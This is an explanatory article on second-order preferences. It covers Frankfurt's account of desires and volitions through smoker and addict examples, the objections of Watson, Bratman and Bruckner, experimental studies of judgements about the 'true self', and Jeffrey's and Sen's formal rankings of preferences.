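# Second-order preferences: defining what people want to want, and what they would want to want

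## First-order desires, second-order desires and volitions

A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. The usual example is a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but wishes he did not. His preference for smoking is first-order because it ranks two things he could do. His wish is second-order because it ranks two preferences he could have, and he wishes for the one he lacks. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of these two levels in a 1971 paper about free will, and the economist Amartya Sen took up a related idea in 1977. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act on human intentions, have since asked whether an AI system serving the smoker should follow his preference or his wish.

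Besides the smoker, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a malevolent person who would prefer not to prefer evil actions, and an idler who would prefer not to prefer shunning work. Such cases bear on the old problem of whether preferences can be criticised. On the view that descends from David Hume, a preference is open to rational criticism only if it clashes with the person's other preferences or rests on a false belief. This view gives no grounds for criticising a smoker who knows the risks and ranks his options consistently. If he also has a second-order preference against smoking, however, his preference for smoking can be criticised on the basis of what he himself prefers.

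### Preferences, utility functions and desires

A preference compares two things. If S is smoking tonight and N is going without, then S ≻ N means that the smoker prefers smoking to going without. Strict preference is asymmetric, so if S ≻ N, then N ≻ S is false. Theorists usually also require a ranking to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, he either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means, for example, that if he ranks smoking above nicotine gum, and gum above going without, he also ranks smoking above going without.

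A utility function represents such a ranking by giving each option a number u, so that S ≻ N exactly when u(S) > u(N). Smoking might get 3, gum 2 and going without 1. An ordinal utility function represents only the order, so 300, 2 and 1 would do equally well. To measure how much he prefers one thing to another, decision theorists use lotteries. If he is indifferent between gum for certain and a coin toss between smoking and going without, the utility of gum is halfway between the utilities of the other two.

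No utility function over these three options can represent the smoker's wish. Two smokers could assign the same utilities to the options even though one is content with his ranking and the other deplores it. To record the difference, the ranking must include preferences themselves, as it does in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's formal treatment of the smoker.

A desire, unlike a preference, has a single object. A person can desire both to smoke and to abstain at the same time without contradiction, but he cannot strictly prefer each to the other. A person can also desire something without trying to get it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of theories of desire, Janet craves a yellow mango, but there are none in the house and she is unwilling to go shopping.

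A second-order preference for preferring abstinence is satisfied once the smoker prefers abstinence to smoking, even if he still has a strong craving, whereas a second-order desire to lose his desire to smoke is satisfied only when the craving is gone. *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces a passage in which the psychologist Keith Stanovich uses the term "prefer" at both levels, writing "I would prefer to prefer not to smoke." He treats the second-order preference as a rival motive to the first-order one, and thinks the conflict between them can make first-order preferences less stable and more sensitive to context, so that they violate the axioms of utility theory. This is one of his reasons for thinking that humans often satisfy those axioms less consistently than bees do.

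### Frankfurt's definitions

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", Frankfurt tried to work out what separates persons from other creatures. He began by noting that the statement "A wants to x" rules out very little. It can be true even if A feels nothing at the thought of x, believes that he does not want to x, also wants to refrain, or would rather die than x. The course page *Frankfurt's Theory* restates what follows in the paper as numbered definitions.

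A *first-order desire* has an action as its object. A smoker, for example, wants to smoke and may also want to refrain. An *effective desire* is a first-order desire that moves the person to act, will move him, or is part of what moves him. A person's *will*, in Frankfurt's sense, consists of his effective desires. When the smoker lights up, his will is the desire to smoke, not the desire to refrain. His will also differs from his intentions, since he may have intended all day to refrain. It changes whenever a different desire becomes effective.

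A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or to be without, a certain first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is the narrower desire for a certain first-order desire to be effective, that is, to be the person's will.

Frankfurt distinguished second-order desires from second-order volitions with the case of a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would understand them better if he felt what they feel. The physician wants to crave the drug. He does not want to take it, so he does not want the craving to move him to act. He therefore has a second-order desire without a second-order volition, and he may have no first-order desire for the drug at all.

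According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the contrast implies that someone with a second-order volition must already have the first-order desire he wants to be moved by. For example, a person who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to win out already has that desire. On this reading, a smoker with no inclination to abstain can want to acquire one, but he cannot yet have a volition in its favour. The numbered definitions in *Frankfurt's Theory* do not include this condition, and it is open to doubt, because a listless man can apparently want to be driven by an ambition he has never felt.

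The same distinction separates two things a smoker may mean when he wishes he did not want to smoke. P. S. Greenspan, a philosopher at the University of Maryland and a former smoker, recalls objecting only to the habit, for its ill effects, and would have been satisfied to give it up and keep the desire. In Frankfurt's terms, this is a volition that the desire to smoke not be effective, without any desire to be rid of it. Another smoker might find the craving itself degrading and want it gone. Locking the cigarettes away could satisfy the first smoker but not the second, who would still have the craving. Greenspan thinks that readers of Frankfurt commonly confuse the two wishes, and that free will in his sense requires only that reflection prevail in action, though the craving may be as strong as ever.

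Frankfurt used three addicts to show what volitions add. All three are equally dependent on a drug and take it. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. He struggles against his craving and fails. The willing addict wants his craving to move him, and if a desire to abstain replaced it, he would do whatever he could to get it back. The wanton addict has no volition either way. He may well feel torn, since he can both want the drug and want not to take it, but he has no preference about which desire moves him, according to another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes.

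Frankfurt called any creature without second-order volitions a wanton, and held that a person must have them. Stanovich describes wantons as creatures without second-order desires, while the MIT handout says they have second-order desires and lack only second-order volitions. Frankfurt's definition requires only that second-order volitions be absent, so a creature with the physician's curiosity about cravings but no such volitions would still be a wanton. The MIT notes describe the link to personhood as somewhat stipulative, since most people would call an adult human without second-order volitions a person. Greenspan answers a similar worry by making wantonness local. Someone can be a wanton about smoking and still have a general capacity to reflect on his desires, which Greenspan's cat lacks.

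Frankfurt built his account of free will from these concepts. A person has free will to the extent that his second-order volitions determine, at least in part, which of his desires moves him to act. The unwilling addict lacks free will because he does not have the will he wants. The willing addict has the will he wants, but only by luck. His craving would have moved him whatever he wanted, so he lacks free will too. The wanton has no second-order volitions for his will to match.

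T. M. Scanlon considers the willing addict morally responsible for taking the drug, because he acts freely, but not the unwilling addict. Greenspan accepts responsibility for having smoked for years despite a higher-order desire to stop. The two views are compatible if the compulsions differ in strength, as they seem to. Frankfurt's unwilling addict struggles in vain, while Greenspan describes a smoker with enough control for each cigarette to count as voluntary.

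### States that resemble a second-order desire

People who complain of wanting the wrong thing often have two conflicting first-order desires and no second-order desire. *Conative Phenomenology* (2015), a post on a philosophy of mind blog, describes Jimmy, who comes across a piece of cake at most three weeks before he means to be fit for the beach. He deliberates, then eats it. The story describes his desires for the cake and for a slimmer waist, but no desire about either of those desires, and the conflict doesn't require one. Jimmy would have a second-order desire if he came to want his appetite for cake gone, even if only as a means to a slimmer waist.

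The philosopher Alfred Mele (1992) defended a stronger claim in *Akrasia, self-control, and second-order desires*, arguing that whether an action counts as self-controlled or weak-willed does not depend on the agent having a relevant higher-order desire at the time. If Mele is right, a smoker's broken resolution is poor evidence that the smoker wants to have different desires. The smoker may have judged that his health mattered more than a cigarette, then acted against that judgement without thinking about his desires for either.

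Conflicts between present and future interests are harder to distinguish from the smoker's case. Suppose he swears on Sunday to stop on Monday, then smokes on Monday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same pattern in a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. The standard economic model cannot produce this pattern because it divides a good's value by (1 + r)^t for a delay of t days, where r is a fixed discount rate. Two apples are then worth 2/(1 + r) times as much as one apple a day earlier, whether the earlier date is today or 50 days away, so the ranking never changes.

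Under hyperbolic discounting, which many psychologists prefer, the discount rate falls as the delay grows. A simple version divides the value of a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay in days. With k = 2, one apple today is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 2/3, so the person takes the single apple. One apple in 50 days is worth 1/101 and two in 51 days are worth 2/103, so he prefers to wait the extra day for two. If the choice is instead between a cigarette and a later gain in health, both the Sunday resolution and the Monday lapse follow from one set of first-order preferences about dated outcomes. The smoker need not have any attitude toward those preferences, though he may form one if he foresees the lapse and wishes that Monday's ranking would be different. But a second-order desire does not require a delay, since a man can wish he did not want the cigarette already in his hand.

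Judging that abstinence is good is also different from wanting to want it. Philosophers often explain the difference by "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is directed at making the world fit it. The smoker may sincerely believe that abstaining would be better for him without wanting his desires to change. A willing addict could hold the same belief and still side with his craving. The physician wants to feel a craving but need not think it would be good to satisfy it. Some philosophers treat preferences as a kind of belief, and on their view the smoker's judgement and his second-order preference are much more alike.

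In a LessWrong discussion of Alicorn's *wanting to want*, a commenter considers Larry, whose upbringing has taught him that homosexuality is wrong and who desperately wants not to desire his male neighbour. The commenter argues that Larry probably has no real second-order desire to stop being gay, only a second-order desire to do the right thing and a mistaken belief about what that is. This is not quite right by Frankfurt's definitions. Larry wants to be rid of a first-order desire, and that is a second-order desire whatever its origin. His desire to do the right thing is first-order, because its object is conduct. Larry's second-order desire does, however, depend on his belief that homosexuality is wrong, and would probably disappear with it. The same is true of a smoker who wants to lose his craving only because he thinks it a sin.

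The smoker may also be wrong about what he wants. Frankfurt's opening list allows that A can want to x while believing that he does not. People can also believe they have a desire that they lack, and they can make both mistakes about second-order desires. A man surrounded by people who disapprove of smoking may come to believe that he wishes he did not want to smoke, when he has no such wish. A commenter on *Stanovich on CEV* asks how to tell a real second-order preference from a belief of this sort. One reply is to ask whether smoking is bad, but smoking can be bad for a man who is happy to want it. His conduct is better evidence. Stanovich mentions joining a programme to quit, seeing a doctor and staying out of smoky bars, and a smoker who does none of these gives some reason to doubt his report. This is not proof, because people can want something without acting on it, as Janet did when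 she wanted a mango but stayed at home.

### Wanting to want, and what one would want to want

What a person wants to want now may differ from what he would want to want under some condition, usually fuller information and clearer thought. Philosophers call the preferences he would then have idealised. Larry wants to be rid of his desire, but he might not if his belief were corrected. A wanton has no volitions about his desires, though he might form some if he reflected. The word "volition" is used for both actual and idealised preferences. For Frankfurt, a volition is a person's present desire about which of his desires should move him to act. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "extrapolated volition" for what a person would want after specified improvements in knowledge, thought and character. The smoker has a volition in Frankfurt's sense if he now wants his desire to abstain to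 determine what he does. His extrapolated volition depends on what he would want after Yudkowsky's improvements, which may differ from what he wants now.

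## Whether the higher-order desire speaks for the person

Many people would say that the smoker who wishes he did not want to smoke really wants to abstain. They take the wish to be his own view of the matter and the craving to be something that happens to him. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. The smoker has a desire to smoke, and he wants that desire not to move him.
2. His wish not to be moved by the craving is his own stand on the conflict, whereas the craving is only something he finds in himself.
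3. What a person really wants is whatever he takes his stand on.
4. What a person really wants should override his other desires when he, or someone acting for him, decides what to do.

If all four are true, the smoker should abstain, and a friend who wants to help should refuse to buy him cigarettes.

The first premise is a factual claim, and it is false of a smoker who is merely torn between a cigarette and his health. The wish it describes must also be about which desire moves him to act. Frankfurt's physician wants to crave a drug, but nobody would infer that he really wants to take it. The third premise is close to a definition of "really wants", so most of the dispute has been about whether the wish is the smoker's own position and, if so, whether it should override the craving. Philosophers use "identification" for the relation that makes a desire a person's own, and in 1971 Frankfurt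 explained it in terms of second-order volitions.

### Watson's objection and the regress

A second-order volition is itself a desire. Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that adding such desires to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Suppose the smoker wants to smoke, wants to abstain, and wants his desire to abstain to win. Two of his three desires favour abstinence, but nothing yet makes those two more truly his than the craving. He might not even care whether his second-order volition prevails, in which case he would be a wanton about his second-order desires, just as Frankfurt's wanton addict is about his first-order ones.

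A third-order desire in favour of the volition does not settle whether the volition is the person's own, because the same question arises about the third-order desire. If a desire is his own only when he has a higher-order desire in its favour that is also his own, he needs an endless series of desires before any of them is his. If the series stops, either the highest desire is not his own, and neither are those below it, or a desire can be his own without support from a higher one. But if the highest desire can be his own without that support, so can a first-order desire, and the craving might be his own too.

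Frankfurt acknowledged in 1971 that nothing except common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" stops a person from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thought a person could end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily, by identifying decisively with one of his first-order desires. He wrote that such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, because the person who makes it has decided that no further question about his second-order volition remains.

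Watson found this reply unhelpful. If the commitment just means the smoker refuses to ask further questions, it is arbitrary. If it does more than that, the commitment makes the desire his own, rather than the order of his desires. Besides, people usually commit themselves to courses of action. The smoker can resolve to give up cigarettes without first forming a view about his desires.

### Frankfurt's later replies

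In his 1987 essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt answered the charge of arbitrariness with an analogy from arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures can keep checking the sum indefinitely. Stopping out of boredom would be arbitrary, but stopping because he is confident that further checks would give the same result would not. Similarly, the smoker's commitment to abstaining is decisive if he makes it without reservation, believing that further inquiry would not require him to change his mind.

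The analogy explains why the smoker may stop reflecting, but it is less clear what his reflection is supposed to find out. A sum has a correct answer whatever the person adding it believes. If there is also a correct answer about what the smoker really wants, his commitment is only evidence of it, and he may be confident and wrong. If his commitment instead creates the answer, his earlier reflection had nothing to get right.

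By 1992 Frankfurt relied more on what he called satisfaction. A wholehearted person has no conflict among his higher-order desires and no active interest in changing which desires move him. This satisfaction is an absence of restlessness in the person's mind as a whole, not a further desire or judgement, so it needs no higher-order desire to support it, and the regress stops.

However, a person can lack restlessness for many reasons. He may be too depressed to care which of his desires moves him, or may have given up hope of changing them. Frankfurt tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the person's lack of interest in change come from understanding and evaluating his own condition. But Watson could then ask what makes that evaluation the person's own. Wholeheartedness also doesn't settle what a smoker really wants if he is ambivalent at every level, and Frankfurt accepted that there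 may be no definite answer in such a case.

### Values and policies

Watson proposed replacing orders of desire with a distinction between wanting and valuing. He took it from Plato, who held that reason is itself a source of motivation and doesn't only calculate how to satisfy the appetites. To value something is to judge it good, and this judgement brings some motivation with it. A person can also desire something without judging it good. In one of Watson's examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player gives the injury no value at all, rather than a small positive value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people value what they desire, but desire it more strongly than their ranking of it would justify. "What he most wants" can therefore mean either the object of a person's strongest desire or the thing he ranks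 highest.

Watson defines a person's values as the ends and principles that he would say, when calm and not deceiving himself, define a good and defensible life. These values, together with his factual beliefs, lead to judgements about what to do, all things considered. He acts freely when these judgements determine what he does, and unfreely when a motive independent of his values prevails. The smoker therefore first asks whether a cigarette is worth having. If he judges that it is not, the same reasons count in favour of wanting his craving not to move him to smoke. On this view, second-order volitions usually result from a person's values, and any special status they have comes from those values.

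The account allows that some cravings reflect what a person values. Watson points out that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them. Someone who has never craved tobacco would find it incomprehensible to end a fine meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed. A smoker may value both the craving and its satisfaction, and feel a loss if the craving disappeared, much as most people would if tasteless capsules replaced food and ended hunger.

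Watson answers the regress by arguing that a person can reject some of his values only on the basis of others. If he stepped back from all of them at once, he would have no point of view from which to judge. This is a better way to end the regress than stopping at an arbitrary order of desire, but it shows only that he must have some values, not which of them speak for him if they conflict. Watson allows that such conflicts may be irresolvable, and he calls it something of a fiction that most people have a coherent conception of the good life. Even people's sincere evaluations can mislead, since a desire may influence them while it lasts. A smoker may think a cigarette worthwhile only when he craves one.

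A man brought up to think divorce wicked may remain averse to it after he no longer sees any justification for staying married. Watson says that this aversion is as independent of the man's values as hunger is. But if the man still believes that divorce is wicked, that belief is one of his values, even if it came from the same upbringing. In a 1987 paper, Watson came to doubt that valuing something is the same as judging it best. For example, a man may stay up smoking with old friends, knowing that he ought to go home, and not feel at all estranged from what he is doing.

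In work from the 1990s onwards, the American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that a person's standpoint lies in their plans, including their policies, or general intentions, about which of their desires to treat as reasons. The smoker might adopt a policy of giving his craving no weight. He would still feel it, but he would not count it as a reason to go outside for a cigarette.

Unlike a wish, such a policy connects the smoker's thoughts and actions over time, because he adopts it on Monday, relies on it on Tuesday and remembers on Friday why he adopted it. Bratman drew on the tradition of John Locke, which explains a person's identity over time by psychological ties such as memory. Policies create ties of this sort and so help to make the smoker's life that of a single agent. Bratman thought that this gives them the authority to speak for him, provided that they don't conflict with his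 other policies of the same kind. This offers an answer to Watson's complaint that a higher-order desire is just another contender, because a policy regulates the competition between desires.

It is less clear that a policy speaks for a person just because it holds his life together. A strict sect can give its members policies that organise their lives for decades. A member may slowly come to feel that these policies are the sect's and not his own, even though he has adopted no others. Someone who lives mostly by impulse has few policies for Bratman to appeal to, yet he may have firm views about which of his impulses are really his.

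### Bruckner's case against giving second-order preferences priority

Even if the smoker's wish speaks for him, it may not follow that he should abstain tonight. In 2011 the philosopher Donald Bruckner treated this as a question about instrumental rationality, meaning what it is rational for a person to do given his own ends. He considered two ways second-order preferences might affect what is rational, and rejected both.

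One view is that a second-order preference always overrides a conflicting first-order one, however weak the second-order preference is. Mele raised the possibility of such a decision theory in 1992, but he also denied that higher-order desires are decisive evaluative judgements. Bruckner found these two positions hard to reconcile. If a second-order preference need not be the person's considered judgement, it is unclear why it should always win.

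Bruckner's example is Kara, who has a second-order preference for preferring to spend money now over saving it. If Kara in fact prefers to save, the trumping view implies that she should spend, which seems wrong. A defender could reply that Kara's second-order preference is only provisional and that an all-things-considered one would trump. Bruckner agrees that her preference carries little force, but he thinks this is because it is a mere second-order preference, without a fully reflective evaluative judgement about the first-order preference. This brings him close to Watson, who holds that the evaluation matters rather than the order of the desire.

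The other view is that a second-order preference adds weight to the first-order preference it favours, but does not always settle what the person should do. The smoker's reasons for abstaining would then count for somewhat more because he wishes he preferred abstinence. Bruckner rejects this too. He holds that second-order preferences matter only for actions that help to change or maintain first-order preferences, and have no bearing on actions aimed at ordinary ends. This is plausible because the smoker's wish is to prefer abstinence. If he forces himself to go without a cigarette tonight but still prefers smoking, his wish is no closer to being satisfied.

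Bruckner proposes ranking second-order preferences in the same ordering as everything else the person wants, so that losing the preference for cigarettes is ranked alongside cigarettes, money and health. Suppose that smoking tonight is worth 1 unit more to the smoker than going without, and that losing his preference for smoking would be worth 10. If a treatment is certain to work, and the money and trouble it takes are worth 4 units to him, he should book it, because he gains 10 − 4 = 6 units. He should also smoke tonight if the cigarette wouldn't affect the treatment. But if it would lower the chance of success to 80 per cent, he should abstain, because the expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units is more than the cigarette is worth.

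This proposal explains why it can be sensible to join a programme to quit and still enjoy a last cigarette. But it depends on Bruckner's assumption that preferring one thing to another always gives a person a reason to pursue it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard denies this, holding that preferences provide reasons only if the person endorses them on reflection. On her view, a craving that the smoker rejects counts for nothing in the calculation. Frankfurt's unwilling addict gives her view some support. If treatment would mean months of frustrated craving, a single ordering could rank it below continued addiction merely because the craving is so strong, even though its strength is what the addict objects to.

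Second-order preferences could still be informative without having priority. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, a paper in normative economics, makes the weaker claim that data about these preferences may help economists learn what people identify with, what they care about and who they wish to become. An economist could accept both this claim and Bruckner's conclusions.

### When the higher-order desire looks worse

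In 1980 the philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined wanting a Porsche while also wanting to be rid of such desires. He might conclude that he ought to get rid of the second-order desire, because it is spoiling his fun. His overall judgement would then favour the desire for the car. A rule that the highest-order desire always wins would give the same result if he also formed a third-order desire to stop disapproving of his taste in cars. But a fourth-order desire could reverse that result, so the rule makes what he really wants depend on how long he keeps thinking about it.

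In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. Given the chance to turn Jim in, he finds he cannot, and reproaches himself. Suppose he also wishes he could stop feeling sympathy for Jim. If that wish speaks for Huck, then he really wants to hand Jim over. Watson's theory gives little help, since Huck also sincerely judges that what he is doing is wrong.

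A defender of Frankfurt can accept that the wish is Huck's own and say that Huck is a better boy than he thinks. These claims are consistent, because a desire can be someone's own without being good. But the defender must then give up the claim that others should act on a person's second-order desire, since nobody should help Huck lose his sympathy. The defender could instead reply that Huck's wish would not survive better information and clearer thought. That may be true, but it replaces what Huck wants with what he would want under those conditions.

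Another difficulty is that manipulation can produce a higher-order desire. A tobacco company that found a way to make its customers glad to crave cigarettes would turn unwilling addicts into willing ones and leave them just as dependent. Frankfurt maintained in 1975 that it does not matter how a person came to identify with the desires that move him. Other philosophers have found this hard to accept and have added conditions about the person's history. Gerald Dworkin required that the identification not result from manipulation or deception. John Christman asked whether the person would have resisted the process that formed his desires if he had attended to it. Both conditions can rule out the endorsement that the tobacco company produced, but Dworkin's requires a way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary upbringing, and Christman's relies on the reactions of a person whom the process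 may already have changed. The same difficulty would arise if an AI system shaped what its users endorse.

Oppression can shape second-order desires without any single manipulator. Marilyn Friedman argued in the 1980s that the higher-order attitudes of a woman raised to be subservient may come from her upbringing, while her first-order frustration is more truly her own. Such a woman may wish that she did not resent deferring to her husband. If the higher-order desire always counts as the person's own view, her resentment does not. Asking what she would endorse on reflection may not help, because she may have learned her standards for reflection from the same people who taught her to defer.

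Readers who side with Huck's sympathy or the wife's resentment usually also think that slavery and subservience are wrong, and these moral views may be why they judge those desires to be the person's own. If so, moral views could also explain the judgement that an addict's craving is not really hers, which is what made Frankfurt's account attractive.

### What experiments show about the true self

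Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who runs experiments on ordinary moral thinking, believes that second-order desires are not what matters when people judge which desires belong to someone's true self. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she did not. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In a reversed case, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug and she wants to fit in. She rejects her aversion just as the first Sandra rejects her craving, yet people tend to count a good desire as part of the true self even when the person rejects it.

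Knobe's third case is meant to be morally neutral. Sandra is now a student who is strongly drawn to one subject and sometimes stays up at night reading about it. On reflection she always concludes that she should study another subject, and she wants to stop wanting the first. According to Knobe, most people see the rejected desire as closer to her true self, the opposite of what the traditional view predicts. He suggests that philosophers linked reflection with the true self because the urges people reject happen to be bad in most familiar cases.

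The cases differ in more than how good the desire is. In the reversed case, Sandra wants to lose her aversion in order to fit in, so readers may doubt that the wish is really her own. In the student case, the late-night reading suggests that she loves the first subject, but the story gives no reason for choosing the second, so readers can easily imagine that her parents chose it for her.

An earlier paper, *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), used a more closely matched pair of stories, loosely based on *Huckleberry Finn*. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to discrimination. In the other, he believes in discrimination but sometimes feels drawn to equality. In both, he wishes he could stop feeling that pull. Each of 54 undergraduates read one story and rated, from 1 (strongly agree) to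 9 (strongly disagree), whether Jim, despite his conscious beliefs, values what he feels drawn to. The average was 4.41 when he felt drawn to equality and 6.63 when he felt drawn to discrimination. For whether his true self drew him that way, the averages were 4.07 and 5.63. Participants' ratings of his feelings and beliefs hardly differed between the stories.

The participants thus gave more credit to a rejected feeling when they approved of it, though their average rating of 4.41 was only just on the agreeing side of the midpoint. The same researchers also asked 327 adults about impulsive and deliberate acts, including how much the person wanted to have the impulse. Judgements about the true self helped to explain why impulsiveness reduced blame for bad acts more than praise for good ones, while judgements about second-order desires did not. But the evidence for that difference was itself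 weak, with a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a further experiment, the researchers told participants that a character was good or evil deep down. This changed judgements of what he valued by only 0.10 standard deviations, so there is little evidence that beliefs about the true self cause judgements about valuing.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested the broader hypothesis that people think everyone's true self is good. In their first study, 130 participants read about people whose behaviour had changed for the better, for the worse or in a morally neutral way. A deadbeat father might become a loving one, or the reverse. Participants chose whether the change came from the person's "true self", his "surface self" (things he had learned from society or others), or neither. They also rated how true he was being to his deepest self. In the second study, 201 liberals and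 conservatives rated changes towards liberal values, such as a sexist becoming egalitarian, and towards conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Chambers (2025), the editor who recommended the paper, confirms in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* that reviewers accepted the plan before any of the data used to answer the question existed. The table compares the results using partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside variation due to other factors. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

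| Effect on true-self judgements | Newman and colleagues | Lee and Feldman |
|---|---|---|
| Moral direction of the change, choice between selves | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
| Moral direction of the change, rating | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
| Match between the change and the participant's politics | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The effect of moral direction is smaller in the replication but still large. On average, participants attributed 2.72 out of four good changes to the true self, 1.46 out of four neutral ones, and 2.14 out of four bad ones, which is still more than half. The political effect is far larger than in the original. On a nine-point scale, liberals rated changes towards liberal values 6.11 and changes towards conservative values 4.89, while conservatives rated them 5.57 and 6.63. Part of the increase may be due to method,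 because Newman and colleagues made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", whereas Lee and Feldman also offered "independent" and "other" and left the 171 people who chose these out of the comparison.

In the story about alcoholism, the one closest to Frankfurt's addict, about 65 per cent of those who read about a change for the better attributed it to the true self, compared with 35 per cent of those who read about a change for the worse. These attributions reversed in the story about a boss, where 59 per cent attributed the bad change to the true self and 44 per cent the good one, although participants' ratings on the nine-point scale still slightly favoured the good change.

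These two studies show that moral approval affects judgements about the true self. They don't test whether rejecting a desire also has an effect, because the stories describe changes in behaviour and do not vary whether anyone has a second-order desire. The original third study came closer to testing this. In one version, a man felt distaste for homosexual behaviour but concluded on reflection that it was acceptable. In the other, he desired men but concluded that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals tended to assign his reflective belief to his true self only in the first version, and conservatives only in the second. However, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report in *The True Self* that many participants assigned both the man's acceptance and his distaste to his true self. Lee and Feldman did not repeat this study, partly because it touched on religion.

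Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, because what people ascribe to it depends on their own values and can contradict all the available evidence. This weakens one argument for the authority of second-order desires. If people would deny that the craving belongs to Sandra's true self whether or not she rejected it, their denial is not evidence that her rejection matters. But this does not refute Frankfurt's theory, because he was trying to explain what makes a will free, and observers may be wrong about that. Watson's objection does not depend on how people judge such cases.

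The experiments are also mostly about judging other people. A smoker who rejects his own craving usually does so because he thinks it bad, so the two explanations are harder to separate in his case than in an observer's. A doctor who feels sure that a patient really wants to stop smoking may be relying on her own opinion of cigarettes, and might feel equally sure about a patient who was content with his craving.

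## Rankings of preference rankings

Weighing a second-order preference against other preferences requires knowing exactly what it ranks. Between 1974 and 1980, Richard Jeffrey, Amartya Sen and Sören Halldén each worked out a way to include preferences among the things a person ranks.

### Jeffrey's preferences among propositions

Economists commonly treat preferences as comparisons between bundles of goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat them as comparisons between propositions. "The smoker prefers smoking to going without" is a proposition rather than a bundle of goods, so on the philosophers' view a person can also have a preference about whether it is true.

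Jeffrey built a logic on this idea in a 1974 paper. He treated "pref" as a connective, an expression that joins two sentences into a longer one, as "and" does. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, compares its grammar to that of the logician C. I. Lewis's symbol for strict implication. Because "S pref N" is itself a sentence, it can stand on either side of another "pref". If S means that the smoker smokes tonight, N means that he goes without, and ≻ replaces "pref", his situation is:

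S ≻ N

(N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)

The two lines are consistent. The second means that he would rather prefer N to S than have the preference he has, not that he already prefers N to S. A person can want a preference he lacks, just as he can prefer rain to sunshine on a sunny day.

Ranking second-order preferences gives third-order preferences. Let W stand for the smoker's wish to prefer not smoking, (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N), and let C stand for the contented smoker's reverse ranking, (S ≻ N) ≻ (N ≻ S). If W ≻ C, he would rather have this wish than be content with his preference for smoking. If C ≻ W, he would rather smoke without regretting his taste for it. A fourth-order preference compares W ≻ C with C ≻ W, and so on without limit.

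Jeffrey's decision theory can also give these propositions numbers. It sets the utility of a proposition equal to the average utility of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the smoker is not quite certain what he prefers, and sees these possibilities:

| Possibility | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking, and smokes | 0.75 | 6 |
| He prefers smoking, but goes without | 0.15 | 0 |
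| He prefers going without, and does | 0.10 | 10 |

He smokes only in the first case, so smoking has a utility of 6. Going without has a utility of (0.15 × 0 + 0.10 × 10) / 0.25 = 4. He therefore prefers smoking. Preferring smoking has a utility of (0.75 × 6 + 0.15 × 0) / 0.90 = 5, whereas preferring to go without has a utility of 10. One utility function thus represents both his preference for smoking and his wish to prefer going without.

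In this example, going without is worth something to him only because it would be a sign that he prefers it. If he changed the last two probabilities to 0.05 and 0.20, the utility of going without would rise to 8, and he would no longer prefer smoking. His preferences therefore depend partly on his beliefs about them. Some philosophers argue that, on plausible assumptions, the link is so close that a rational person must prefer the preferences he already has.

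### Sen's meta-rankings

Jeffrey's formula for the smoker ranks preferences between two options, whereas Sen ranked whole orderings of outcomes, an idea he introduced in a 1974 essay. Returning to it in *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected that economists gave each person a single ordering and expected it to describe his interests, his choices and his view of what he ought to do. A person who has several orderings available can also rank them, and Sen called the result a meta-ranking.

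He applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately and each can confess or stay silent. The table gives example prison terms for each outcome and shows how one prisoner might rank the outcomes under three orderings.

| His choice, the other's choice | Years in prison (his, the other's) | Selfish | Assurance | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, silent | 2, 2 | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
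| Confess, silent | 0, 20 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Confess, confess | 10, 10 | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| Silent, confess | 20, 0 | 4th | 4th | 2nd |

A selfish prisoner confesses regardless of what the other does, because he then serves no time instead of two years if the other stays silent, and ten years instead of twenty if the other confesses. Two selfish prisoners therefore serve ten years each. A prisoner with the assurance ordering stays silent if he expects the other to do so, and otherwise confesses. A prisoner with the other-regarding ordering always stays silent.

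Sen's moral meta-ranking puts the other-regarding ordering first, the assurance ordering second and the selfish ordering last. If both prisoners act on the other-regarding ordering, they serve two years each instead of ten, which is better even by the selfish ordering. A selfish prisoner can therefore see that both prisoners would do better if they acted as though they had different preferences.

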